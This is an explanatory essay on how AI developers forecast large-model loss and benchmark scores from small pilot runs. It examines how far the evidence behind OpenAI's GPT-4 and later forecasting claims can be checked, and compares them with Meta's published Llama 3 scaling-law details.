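# Developers' unverifiable claims to have predicted frontier AI performance from small training runs

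## How small training runs are used to forecast a large one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. Some of the companies that build them say they predicted how well a new model would perform by training much smaller models first and extending the trend. In the best-known example, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its compute or less. OpenAI published two plots in support but did not release the numbers behind them. How much an outsider should believe such a claim depends partly on how the forecasting works, and the basic method is simple.

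### Compute, loss and the text they refer to

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Chinchilla, described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 6 × 10^23 operations. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 operations, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

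Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average penalty over the text. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. The penalty is 1 bit (0.693 nats) if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 3 bits (2.08 nats) if it gave that token a probability of one eighth.

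Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, points out that the penalties, added up in bits, also give the size of the smallest file the model could help compress the text into. This is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, can describe training a language model as training a compressor. The "perplexity" in his title is the same quantity on another scale, and its logarithm, log-perplexity, is the loss per token.

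A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text it was measured on, because the same model gets different figures on code and prose. Developers measure loss on a held-out dataset, text that they keep out of training, because a model can do well on passages it has already seen by remembering them. Kaplan's group held out 660 million of its 22.9 billion tokens. OpenAI has used its own source code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a series of 13 OpenAI models, all measured on one fixed sample of that code. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on unfamiliar kinds of text fell roughly in step with loss on the familiar kind, staying higher by a roughly constant amount, so a trend on one text carries some information about another.

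Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts the same page into fewer, longer tokens. Each token is then harder to guess, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole page equally well. Kaplan's group warned that some of the constants in its formulas depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by bytes of text instead of tokens. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, reports loss in bits per byte. Loss figures from two companies can't be compared if the text, tokenizer or unit is unstated.

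### Why a developer wants a forecast

Developers can train a small model repeatedly to test different settings, but this is impractical for the largest models. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it is typically feasible to train such models only once, and OpenAI similarly explained its work on prediction by saying that extensive tuning is impractical for a run the size of GPT-4's. The size of the model, the amount of training text and the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) all have to be right the first time. Researchers therefore often choose them by extrapolating from smaller runs, a practice that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) survey in *(Mis)Fitting*.

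A forecast also helps developers check the engineering of a large run. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, lists what has to keep working as runs grow: the training objective, the data, the network design, the optimiser that updates the parameters, and the hardware and software underneath. A fault in the network design, for example, can make training diverge or stall. If a large model's final loss is well above the forecast from smaller models, there is probably a fault of this kind, while a loss that matches the forecast gives developers some reassurance. OpenAI wrote that it compared its predictions with the finished GPT-4 to gain confidence in the training. It also wanted to know a model's abilities beforehand because this could improve decisions about safety and deployment, but that requires predicting much more than loss.

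### From pilot runs to a curve

The method relies on a 2020 finding by Kaplan's group that loss falls as a power of compute, model size and data, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later, Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models and revised the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's group had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times more text, whereas Hoffmann's group recommended increasing both in equal proportion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, later questioned some of the constants that Hoffmann's group reported.

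To make a forecast, a developer first trains several small pilot models with one recipe, meaning the same kind of network, mix of text, tokenizer and optimiser. Some settings have to change with model size, so the recipe must include rules for changing them. Hoffmann's group found that the learning rate should decline over a period matched to the length of the run, and traced part of the 2020 paper's different advice to its use of the same schedule for every run. The recipe also needs a rule for dividing compute between model size and amount of text. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that some developers deliberately train small models on more text than Hoffmann's ratio recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Developers who do this can still make a forecast, as long as the pilot models follow the same rule as the large one.

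The developer then measures each pilot's final loss on the same held-out text and fits a scaling law to the results. OpenAI used this form for GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and a sets the size of that term. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which is assumed to remain however much compute is used. A computer adjusts a, b and c to fit the curve as closely as possible to the measured points.

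OpenAI took the constant c from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which interprets it as the unpredictability of the data itself, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because nobody can always guess the next word. The paper could estimate c for images, but it reported that even the largest language models of the time did not yet allow a meaningful estimate for text. In a forecast for text, c is therefore usually one more fitted number, with no independent measurement to check it against. Leaving it out can be worse. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted six models of the public Pythia family without the constant, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two.

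Once the three numbers are known, the developer puts the large run's compute into the formula to get a predicted loss. The extrapolation factor is the large run's compute divided by that of the largest pilot, and uncertainty grows with it. No principle guarantees that the curve continues past the largest pilot. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, advise keeping some pilot runs out of the fit to test whether the curve predicts their losses, and warn that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the law a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

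The last step is to finish the large run and compare the result with the forecast. Kaplan's group showed that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the later part of the same run, so forecasting is much easier for a developer who waits until the large model is half trained than for one who has only the small models' results.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. The large run's compute is 1, each pilot's compute is a fraction of that, and the true curve has a = 0.2, b = -0.1 and c = 1.0, with loss in nats per token.

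| Compute (large run = 1) | Loss | Part above the floor of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 (pilot) | 2.26 | 1.26 |
| 10^-6 (pilot) | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 10^-4 (pilot) | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (forecast) | 1.20 | 0.20 |

The developer has results only from the three pilots. Loss falls by 0.466 from the first pilot to the second, which uses 100 times as much compute, and by 0.294 over the next hundredfold increase. The second drop is 63 percent of the first. If the drops keep shrinking at that rate, the next two hundredfold increases, an extrapolation factor of 10,000, will lower loss by 0.185 and then 0.117, to 1.20 at full compute. The fitted formula makes the same calculation in one step.

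The smallest pilot gives the correct token a probability of about 10 percent, and the large model is forecast to give it about 30 percent (both are geometric averages). With an exponent of -0.1, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute.

A developer who assumed that the floor, c, was zero and drew a pure power law through the two larger pilots would forecast 1.05 instead of 1.20. Real measurements also contain noise, which a developer cannot detect when fitting three unknowns to only three points.

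### What "predicted performance" can mean

Everything so far concerns loss, which is the narrowest meaning of "performance" and the one for which forecasts are best supported. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* argues that clear scaling laws exist only for the relation between model size, the amount of text from one fixed source, and loss on that source, and that people apply the idea far more widely than the evidence warrants.

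A second meaning is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme. For programming problems, the usual score is the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that succeed. Developers can try to forecast scores directly. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a curve fitted to smaller runs predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute to within three percentage points on average. That is useful, but the extrapolation is short. A forecast of loss does not necessarily provide a forecast of scores, because a model learns whatever is in its training text, and a lot of web text is gossip and forum chatter. According to the same essay on scaling, hard mathematics often has a lower loss than a rambling blog because it is more orderly. A model can get better at predicting web text for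 a long time while its ability to solve new mathematical problems barely improves.

Training after the text-prediction stage further weakens the link between loss and capability. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of the first stage. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the gap for models whose parameters are public. Among those that reason at length before answering, scores on a composite index of capability rose over time even when loss stayed the same, about half as fast as the scores of the best public models overall.

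Benchmark scores are noisy. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on different datasets. They judged that loss on a fixed dataset would be an unfair measure for this comparison, so they used benchmark scores, but the noise made their results less clear.

Readers outside the field are likely to have the third meaning in mind, which is how useful or dangerous the model will be in the world. For example, it might save a programmer an afternoon or let a novice break into a hospital's network. This depends on the tools people connect to the model, the safeguards around it and who is using it. Formulas of the kind above have no terms for these, so a company can forecast loss accurately and still be surprised by what its customers do with the model. Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, concedes that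 loss is detached from evaluations anyone can act on. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses this weakness.

### Predictions on record, and claims open to audit

A forecast is convincing to others only if they can tell that it was made before the result. A pre-registered prediction is dated and placed where others can see it before anyone knows the outcome. Medical researchers do something similar when they enter a trial's plan in a public registry. A dated file on a company's own server may be genuine, but outsiders have only the company's word for what it contained and when. OpenAI said it "registered" some of its GPT-4 forecasts, which could mean that it recorded them publicly or only internally.

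A claim is auditable if someone other than its author can obtain the evidence needed to confirm or refute it. Many auditable claims are never audited. If a laboratory publishes its small models, held-out text and training logs, a graduate student could refit the curve in a weekend, and the claim is auditable even if nobody does. But outsiders cannot audit a claim about loss on private code from a model whose compute is secret.

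Whether a claim can be verified also depends on who is checking it. An auditor with access to the company could check it in an afternoon if the records survive. If they don't, nobody can check it, including the company. An unverifiable claim may still be true, and a developer may have good commercial reasons for keeping its figures private. But to verify a claim about loss, outsiders would need only a table with the compute and final loss of each run, and a forecast with a date they can confirm.

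## What the GPT-4 report states and what it leaves out

OpenAI set out its forecasting claim for GPT-4 in "Predictable Scaling", a section of about two pages in a report of nearly a hundred. The section describes two forecasts, one of the model's loss on a private body of computer code and the other of its pass rate on part of a public programming test. The forecasts extrapolate different distances beyond the small models, and the evidence for the loss forecast is simpler to interpret. The abstract refers to them together as "some aspects" of the model's performance.

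OpenAI also reported GPT-4's results on more than thirty exams, from the bar exam to a sommelier theory test, but published no forecast for any of them. Near the end of the report, OpenAI uses looser wording and credits predictable scaling with accurate predictions of "the loss and capabilities of GPT-4". The capability forecast it published covered only part of one programming test, which is thin evidence for a claim about "capabilities".

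### The loss forecast

OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and measured each one's final loss on a dataset derived from the company's internal codebase. It then fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the results and used it to predict the loss at GPT-4's compute. OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after the large run started, without using any partial results from that run. The absence of partial results matters more than the timing, because early losses would have made the forecast much easier. A forecast from the small models alone is just as impressive shortly after the run starts as before it, provided nobody adjusted the fit after seeing early losses, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word that nobody did.

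OpenAI chose its own codebase as the test text, explaining that it was large, convenient and absent from the training set. A company's unpublished code is about as safe from memorisation as text can be, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure any model's loss on it. Code is also only one kind of text, and OpenAI gave no matching forecast for ordinary prose.

OpenAI published the result as a plot. A dotted curve, fitted only to the small models, runs down to GPT-4's point, which is a little above one bit per word. If a "word" is a token, GPT-4 gave the correct token a probability of slightly under one half, as a geometric average. But OpenAI did not define "word", and the caption describes the dataset as code tokens, so the value can't be compared with another company's.

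OpenAI wrote that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", but gave no number for the predicted loss, the actual loss or the difference between them. The difference is hard to read from the plot because the vertical axis also covers the smallest models, whose loss is far higher, which compresses the region around GPT-4. Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. On the invented curve used earlier to explain the method, with a = 0.2, b = -0.1 and c = 1.0, cutting the large run's compute to a quarter would raise its loss by only 0.03 nats, or about 0.04 bits. A plotting symbol would hide a gap of that size, though it would be equivalent to wasting three quarters of the training compute.

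### How far the forecasts reached

OpenAI wrote that the small models in the loss forecast used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4. Taken literally, this means every small model used at least a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and some could have used half of it, which would have made the forecast easy. OpenAI evidently meant that even the largest of the small models used only a ten-thousandth.

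The abstract supports this reading, because "no more than 1/1,000th" can only be an upper limit on the small models' compute. The plot rules out the literal reading, that no small model used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), a survey that reprints the plot, points out that its compute axis covers a factor of ten billion from the smallest model to GPT-4. On its launch page for GPT-4, OpenAI left out "at most" and wrote "10,000x less compute" for the loss and "1,000x less" for the programming test.

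The predictions therefore extrapolate by a factor of at least 10,000 in compute for loss and at least 1,000 for the programming test. The abstract's "1/1,000th" is the looser limit and covers both. In the loss plot, the small models span about six powers of ten in compute, and the curve must then hold for another four with no measurements in between. The limits apply to each small run separately. OpenAI did not give the runs' combined compute, and ten runs at 1/1,000th each would have used one percent of GPT-4's compute in total.

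These are all ratios, because OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 on both plots and did not publish the actual figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The group based this estimate, which it labels "low-precision", on the training hardware and the length of the run, neither of which OpenAI disclosed in its report. The table below uses the estimate to convert the ratios into operations. Its last column shows what could be trained with each amount of compute at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens of text per parameter. That column gives only a sense of scale, since OpenAI did not publish the proportions it used.

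| Run | Share of GPT-4's compute | Operations (FLOP) | Model at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in the loss plot | 10^-10 | about 2 × 10^15 | 4 million parameters |
| Upper limit, loss forecast | 10^-4 | about 2 × 10^21 | 4 billion parameters |
| Upper limit, programming forecast | 10^-3 | about 2 × 10^22 | 13 billion parameters |
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 1 | about 2 × 10^25 | not applicable |

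Any error in Epoch AI's figure changes every number in the operations column by the same factor but leaves the ratios unchanged. By that estimate, the largest model used for the loss forecast was trained with about 1/280 of Chinchilla's compute, which made it a modest research model by 2022 standards.

### The pass-rate formula

The second forecast concerns HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in the programming language Python. For each problem, a model writes a short function to match a description, and automatic tests decide whether the function works. OpenAI explained that it wanted to predict something easier to interpret than loss. It proposed this relationship:

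−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

Here P is a set of problems and E_P is the average over it. For a model trained with compute C, the calculation takes the logarithm of the share of successful attempts at each problem, averages these logarithms over the problems and reverses the sign. The constants α and k are positive, so the result falls as compute grows. A model that solved every problem on every attempt would score zero.

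Like loss, the measure uses a negative logarithm, but of the probability that a program works rather than the probability given to the correct token. This similarity makes a power law a natural guess. Unlike the loss curve, the formula has no constant floor, so it implies that every problem in the set would eventually be solved with enough compute. Because GPT-4's compute is 1 on OpenAI's scale, α is the forecast for GPT-4.

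If α were 0.5 and k were 0.1 (invented values), the formula would give a geometric average pass rate of 14 percent for a model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute, 37 percent for one with a thousandth, and 61 percent for GPT-4 itself. The average is geometric because it comes from undoing the logarithm in the formula.

A geometric average can differ greatly from the score that benchmark tables report. If a model solves one problem on 90 percent of its attempts and another on 10 percent, its ordinary average is 50 percent. The mean of the two logarithms corresponds to a geometric average of only 30 percent, the square root of 0.9 × 0.1. A model that solves both problems half the time scores 50 percent on either average. Two models with the same ordinary average can therefore differ widely on OpenAI's measure.

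The measure also rises more from a gain on a hard problem than from an equal gain on an easy one. Raising the weak problem from 10 to 20 percent lifts the geometric average from 30 to 42 percent, whereas raising the strong one from 90 to 100 percent lifts it only to 32. Either change raises the ordinary average to 55 percent. This sensitivity helps forecasters detect improvement while a model still fails most of the time.

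OpenAI did not publish a forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval score, which was 67.0 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Nobody could calculate that score from the mean logarithm of the pass rates without knowing how the rates vary from problem to problem, and the calculation would still leave out the problems that OpenAI had excluded.

### Which problems counted

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a model never solves would make the average minus infinity too. OpenAI avoided this by choosing problems and models so that every model solved every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. Low pass rates are also hard to measure, because estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 even roughly takes several tens of thousands of attempts.

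The restriction makes sense statistically, but it keeps only the problems that small models can already solve sometimes. Bowman describes cases where a model consistently fails at a task and another, trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well. A forecaster following OpenAI's rule would have dropped such a task before fitting the curve. More sampling helps to some extent, because a model that fails a problem in a hundred attempts may solve it once in a hundred thousand. Even so, the method works best for abilities that small models already show, and a developer worried about dangerous surprises will most want to know about abilities that they don't.

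OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 by difficulty into six buckets of about 25, based on the smaller models' performance. It published a plot for only the third easiest bucket, so the published evidence for the programming forecast covers about 15 percent of the test.

OpenAI called the predictions for this bucket "very accurate" and wrote that those for the other five "performed almost as well". Taken at face value, the second phrase means that OpenAI plotted the best of the six results, which will usually make the method look more accurate than it is. A bucket near the middle is still a reasonable choice because it offers the most usable measurements. Pass rates on the easiest problems crowd together near 100 percent, and few small models ever solve the hardest ones. OpenAI gave a similar reason, writing that it could accurately estimate the logarithms for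 several smaller models on the plotted problems. It did not state whether it had picked the bucket before or after seeing GPT-4's results.

Another complication is that OpenAI found about a quarter of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data, which it disclosed in an appendix to the report. GPT-4 scored 65.6 percent on the problems OpenAI had not found there, compared with 67.0 percent overall, so the effect on the headline score was small. Leaked problems could distort a forecast more than a score, because large models tend to memorize more of their training text than small ones, which would bend the trend between them. OpenAI did not say whether it removed the leaked problems from its buckets. Given how little the score changed, the leaked problems probably did not matter much.

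### What OpenAI volunteered

OpenAI disclosed several weaknesses, including that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest bucket, which no outsider could have discovered. It did not publish the size of the miss. One possible cause is that a small share of attempts fails whatever the model's ability, perhaps because a problem's description is ambiguous. Pass rates would then level off below 100 percent, but the formula predicts that they keep approaching it. The measure also magnifies errors near 100 percent. A forecast of 99 percent and a result of 95 percent are only four points apart, but their negative logarithms, 0.010 and 0.051, differ fivefold. The miss may therefore have been trivial in practice, or it may have been an early sign that the formula was wrong. Researchers have since tried the formula on models whose results anyone can inspect.

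OpenAI hypothesized that its formula holds for all of HumanEval, but warned that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow. It also gave an example of a task it considered hard to predict, Hindsight Neglect, which came from a competition for tests on which larger models do worse. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when the outcome went against them. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, so extending their results would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

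In the report, OpenAI wrote that it had "developed methodology" to predict measures of capability, but on the launch page it wrote only that it was "starting to develop" such methodology, now that it could predict loss. The launch page's wording better fits the evidence, since the report plots a capability prediction for only one bucket of problems.

### What is missing

The report lacks almost everything that a reader would need to repeat either fit. OpenAI did not give the number of small runs, or the compute, parameter count and amount of text for each. A reader can count the points on the plots but cannot tell whether every run appears there. A company that trained forty small models and fitted its curve to the ten that best followed a smooth trend could produce the same plot as a company that trained ten and used them all.

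The report also omits the values of a, b, c, α and k. The most useful of these would be c, the irreducible loss, because a forecast four orders of magnitude beyond the data depends heavily on it. The plots have no error bars, and OpenAI gave no range for either forecast. Without a range, or even a numerical error, "high accuracy" has no definite meaning, because outsiders don't know how large a miss OpenAI would still have counted as a success. The codebase is private, and OpenAI described neither its size nor its programming languages.

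OpenAI wrote that it "registered" its HumanEval predictions before training completed, using only information available before training. It did not name a registry, reproduce the document or give a date, and it did not say it had registered the loss forecast. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the system card (a safety document attached to the report). The public first learned of the forecasts in March 2023, by which time OpenAI could have known the results for seven months. The credits name two "capability prediction" co-leads, Mo Bavarian and Benjamin Sokolowsky. This is mild evidence that forecasting was an organised part of the project, in which case it is likely to have left records.

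The report also gives no account of any earlier attempts at prediction. On its launch page, OpenAI called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time, so readers know of one success but not how many failures, if any, came before it. The company had rebuilt its training system over the previous two years and had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a "test run", in which it found and fixed some bugs. It would have been natural to try a forecast on that model too. If OpenAI did, the result would be informative whether the forecast succeeded or failed, but neither the page nor the report includes it.

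The last omission is GPT-4's training compute, which is also the one outsiders have documented most formally. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a transparency scorecard from a university research centre, gave GPT-4 zero for disclosing its training compute, even though a figure with one significant digit would have earned the point. GPT-4 also received zero for data size, hardware and development time. For checking the forecasts, though, the missing compute figure is one of the less serious gaps, because a curve fitted to fractions of GPT-4's compute has the same shape as one fitted to absolute numbers. OpenAI could therefore have released a table of fractions and losses and kept the total secret.

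### OpenAI's reasons and its promises

In the report, OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said competition was the main reason, according to Kahn's *Fortune* article *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (2023). Sutskever did not want rivals to replicate the work quickly. He described safety mostly as a future reason, one that would become more important as models became capable of serious harm. Some computer scientists criticized the omissions. Kahn quotes Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI, who complained that the 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set.

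The commercial argument for withholding details is reasonable for some of the missing items. Competitors could have used GPT-4's compute to judge how much to spend, and the fitted exponent to gauge how efficient OpenAI's methods were. The argument is much weaker for the predicted and actual loss, which readers could already measure from the report's plot. Printing both to two decimal places would have revealed very little more, and so would giving an error range or the number of small runs. Safety is an even weaker reason to withhold these figures, because knowing whether the forecast was off by half a percent or five percent would not help anyone build or misuse a model. OpenAI's stated reasons cover the report as a whole and do not address the forecasts separately.

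OpenAI also wrote that it was committed to independent auditing of its technologies and had shared some first steps in the system card, but it gave no date and named no auditor. In the work described there, more than fifty outside experts looked for harmful outputs, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. This work examined the model's behavior, not the scaling forecasts. OpenAI also planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, rather than check whether its published claims were true.

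OpenAI made a more specific promise at the end of the section on scaling. It planned to refine its methods and "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. This is stricter than what it did for GPT-4, when it forecast the loss just after training started and the HumanEval results at some unstated point before training ended. It is also broader, since "various capabilities" covers much more than one programming test. But OpenAI again did not say where it would register the predictions or who could see them. A file on its own servers would meet the wording of the promise, so the evidence that OpenAI kept it has to come from what it published with its later models.

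## Similar statements by OpenAI and other developers

### OpenAI's promise after GPT-4

GPT-4.5 is the best test of OpenAI's promise to register forecasts before large training runs. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and described it as its largest language model. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes data and training in about a page of general terms, with no scaling curve, predicted loss or registered forecast. The news article *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

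OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout the training of GPT-4.5. It also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, seven days of access to an earlier version of the model and some of OpenAI's internal test results. Tests during training can reveal unexpected capabilities before release, but they come too late to help a company decide whether to start the run. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that outside tests of a fully trained model support only limited assurances about safety, and this limitation is a good argument for forecasting.

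GPT-5 is a weaker test than GPT-4.5 of OpenAI's promise of forecasts before "large model training". OpenAI did not define "large", and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. For a preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI published curves of performance against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem. These curves show how much a finished model improves when it thinks longer, so they are not forecasts from small training runs.

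A registered forecast would have been especially useful for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's safety framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company determined during development that Astra might reach this level. It then strengthened its safeguards and paused ongoing work that did not comply with them. In this account, OpenAI did not say whether it reached that conclusion by extrapolating from smaller models or by testing Astra itself. The card's short section on training also contains no forecast.

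OpenAI's descriptions of how it trained GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra include no registered forecast. The company may still have kept its promise by registering predictions internally. System cards are mainly about safety testing, so the lack of a scaling forecast in one is less significant than it would be in a technical report. But OpenAI had hoped that other developers would register predictions too, and they can't easily follow its example if its own predictions are unpublished.

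### What OpenAI's staff said about GPT-4.5

OpenAI said more about prediction in "Pre-Training GPT-4.5", an April 2025 video conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three staff members. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) identifies the staff members as Alex Paino, who worked on the training data and led the machine learning side; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency.

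The staff named two defining features of the GPT models: developers can predict their test loss (loss on held-out text), and lower test loss brings greater intelligence, in ways the staff called mysterious. OpenAI had already made the first claim about GPT-4. The second is much harder to test, because the staff gave no formula for how much intelligence a given drop in loss brings.

Members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team said that the company's internal codebase was still their best held-out data, two years after the GPT-4 report, and joked that a model is its loss on that code. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by a company that sells tools for tracking training runs, explains that the team trusted this loss more than public benchmarks because benchmark questions often appear in training data. One speaker, quoted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, also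 said that the results of scaling research are "very dependent on the metric that you choose".

The staff gave no predicted loss, measured loss or error for GPT-4.5, but they described several surprises. Some parts of their work scaled differently from others, the finished model had subtle abilities that nobody had expected, and some changes made during the run helped more than anticipated. If those changes lowered the loss, a forecast made before the run should have been too high, and a forecast revised afterwards would no longer have been based on small models alone. The staff also said they were still revising their methods for fitting scaling laws.

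It is also unclear how far OpenAI had to extrapolate for any forecast of GPT-4.5. By the company's convention, each whole number in the GPT series represents about 100 times more compute, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 10 times more than GPT-4. OpenAI also did several very large trial runs beforehand. If it fitted the curve to those runs, or to GPT-4 itself, it could have extrapolated over a much smaller increase in compute than for GPT-4's loss forecast, where the increase was at least 10,000-fold. A shorter extrapolation is more likely to succeed, so its success would be less impressive.

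Public reaction to GPT-4.5 was harder to predict than the model's loss. Deciphr AI quotes a speaker who said that people liked the model much more than OpenAI had expected. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* calls it a letdown, mainly because OpenAI had released so many improved models since GPT-4 that the gain from extra compute was hard to see. Both reactions are compatible with an accurate loss forecast.

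### Altman's broader claim

Altman had made a more sweeping claim two months before that conversation, in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He added that developers can apparently spend any amount and get "continuous and predictable gains", because the scaling laws behind this are "accurate over many orders of magnitude". He gave no data, did not name the laws and did not say how he measured intelligence.

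Altman was writing about intelligence, and he included the computing used to run a model as well as to train it. The formula OpenAI published for GPT-4's loss contains only training compute. His statement would be defensible if it were about loss. In 2020, Kaplan's group found regular trends in loss across more than seven orders of magnitude, and OpenAI's own plot for GPT-4 covers ten.

A logarithm also has a different shape from the loss curve. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, every hundredfold increase in compute adds the same amount of intelligence. On the invented loss curve from the first section, successive hundredfold increases lower loss by 0.466, 0.294, 0.185 and 0.117. Both relationships can hold only if the last drop in loss adds as much intelligence as the first, which was about four times as large. That may be true, since the easiest gains in predicting text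 come from spelling and grammar and later gains may need more reasoning, but an accurate loss forecast does not establish it.

Altman went on to argue that the value of greater intelligence means there is "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". OpenAI depends on that investment, so readers have more reason than usual to ask for the figures.

OpenAI's researchers have sometimes made weaker claims. In the slides for his talk *Intuitions on Language Models* (2024), Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, wrote that scaling "reliably improves loss". This claim gives only the direction of change, so almost any larger model with a lower loss would confirm it. A forecast of GPT-4's final loss, by contrast, could have been wrong even if GPT-4 had outperformed every other model.

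### Llama 3: choosing the size of the model

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) describes extrapolating from small training runs as commonplace for the most advanced language models, naming Google's PaLM and Chinchilla alongside GPT-4. But developers often extrapolate to choose settings for a large run, and that single run can't show whether they chose the best ones. Publishing a forecast of performance is riskier, because the finished model's performance can show that the forecast was wrong.

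Meta did both for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, and published much more than OpenAI had. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest version was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations. For the small runs, it gives the range of compute and model sizes, the learning rates, and the batch sizes (how much text the model processes between updates).

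Meta trained the small models, which had between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, with compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations. At each budget it tried several model sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses and took the lowest point as the best size. It then fitted a power law to the amount of training text at those lowest points:

N*(C) = AC^α

Here N* is the best number of training tokens for compute C. Meta reported α = 0.53 and A = 0.29, and wrote that extending this law to the flagship's compute suggested a model with 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The parabolas became flatter as compute grew, so a slightly wrong size would have little effect on performance, and Meta chose 405 billion parameters.

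Because Meta printed both constants, anyone can repeat the last step of its calculation, but the result doesn't match Meta's figure. With 0.53 and 0.29, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, which at six operations per parameter per token would imply a model of about 600 billion parameters. An exponent of 0.538 gives 16.8 trillion tokens, close to Meta's figure, so Meta probably dropped the later digits when it printed the constant. The mismatch shows how sensitive a long extrapolation is, since a change of 0.008 in the exponent moves the result by 60 percent, but it is little evidence of Llama 3's quality. Nobody can run the same check on OpenAI's curve, because OpenAI published none of its constants.

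### Llama 3: predicting a benchmark score in two steps

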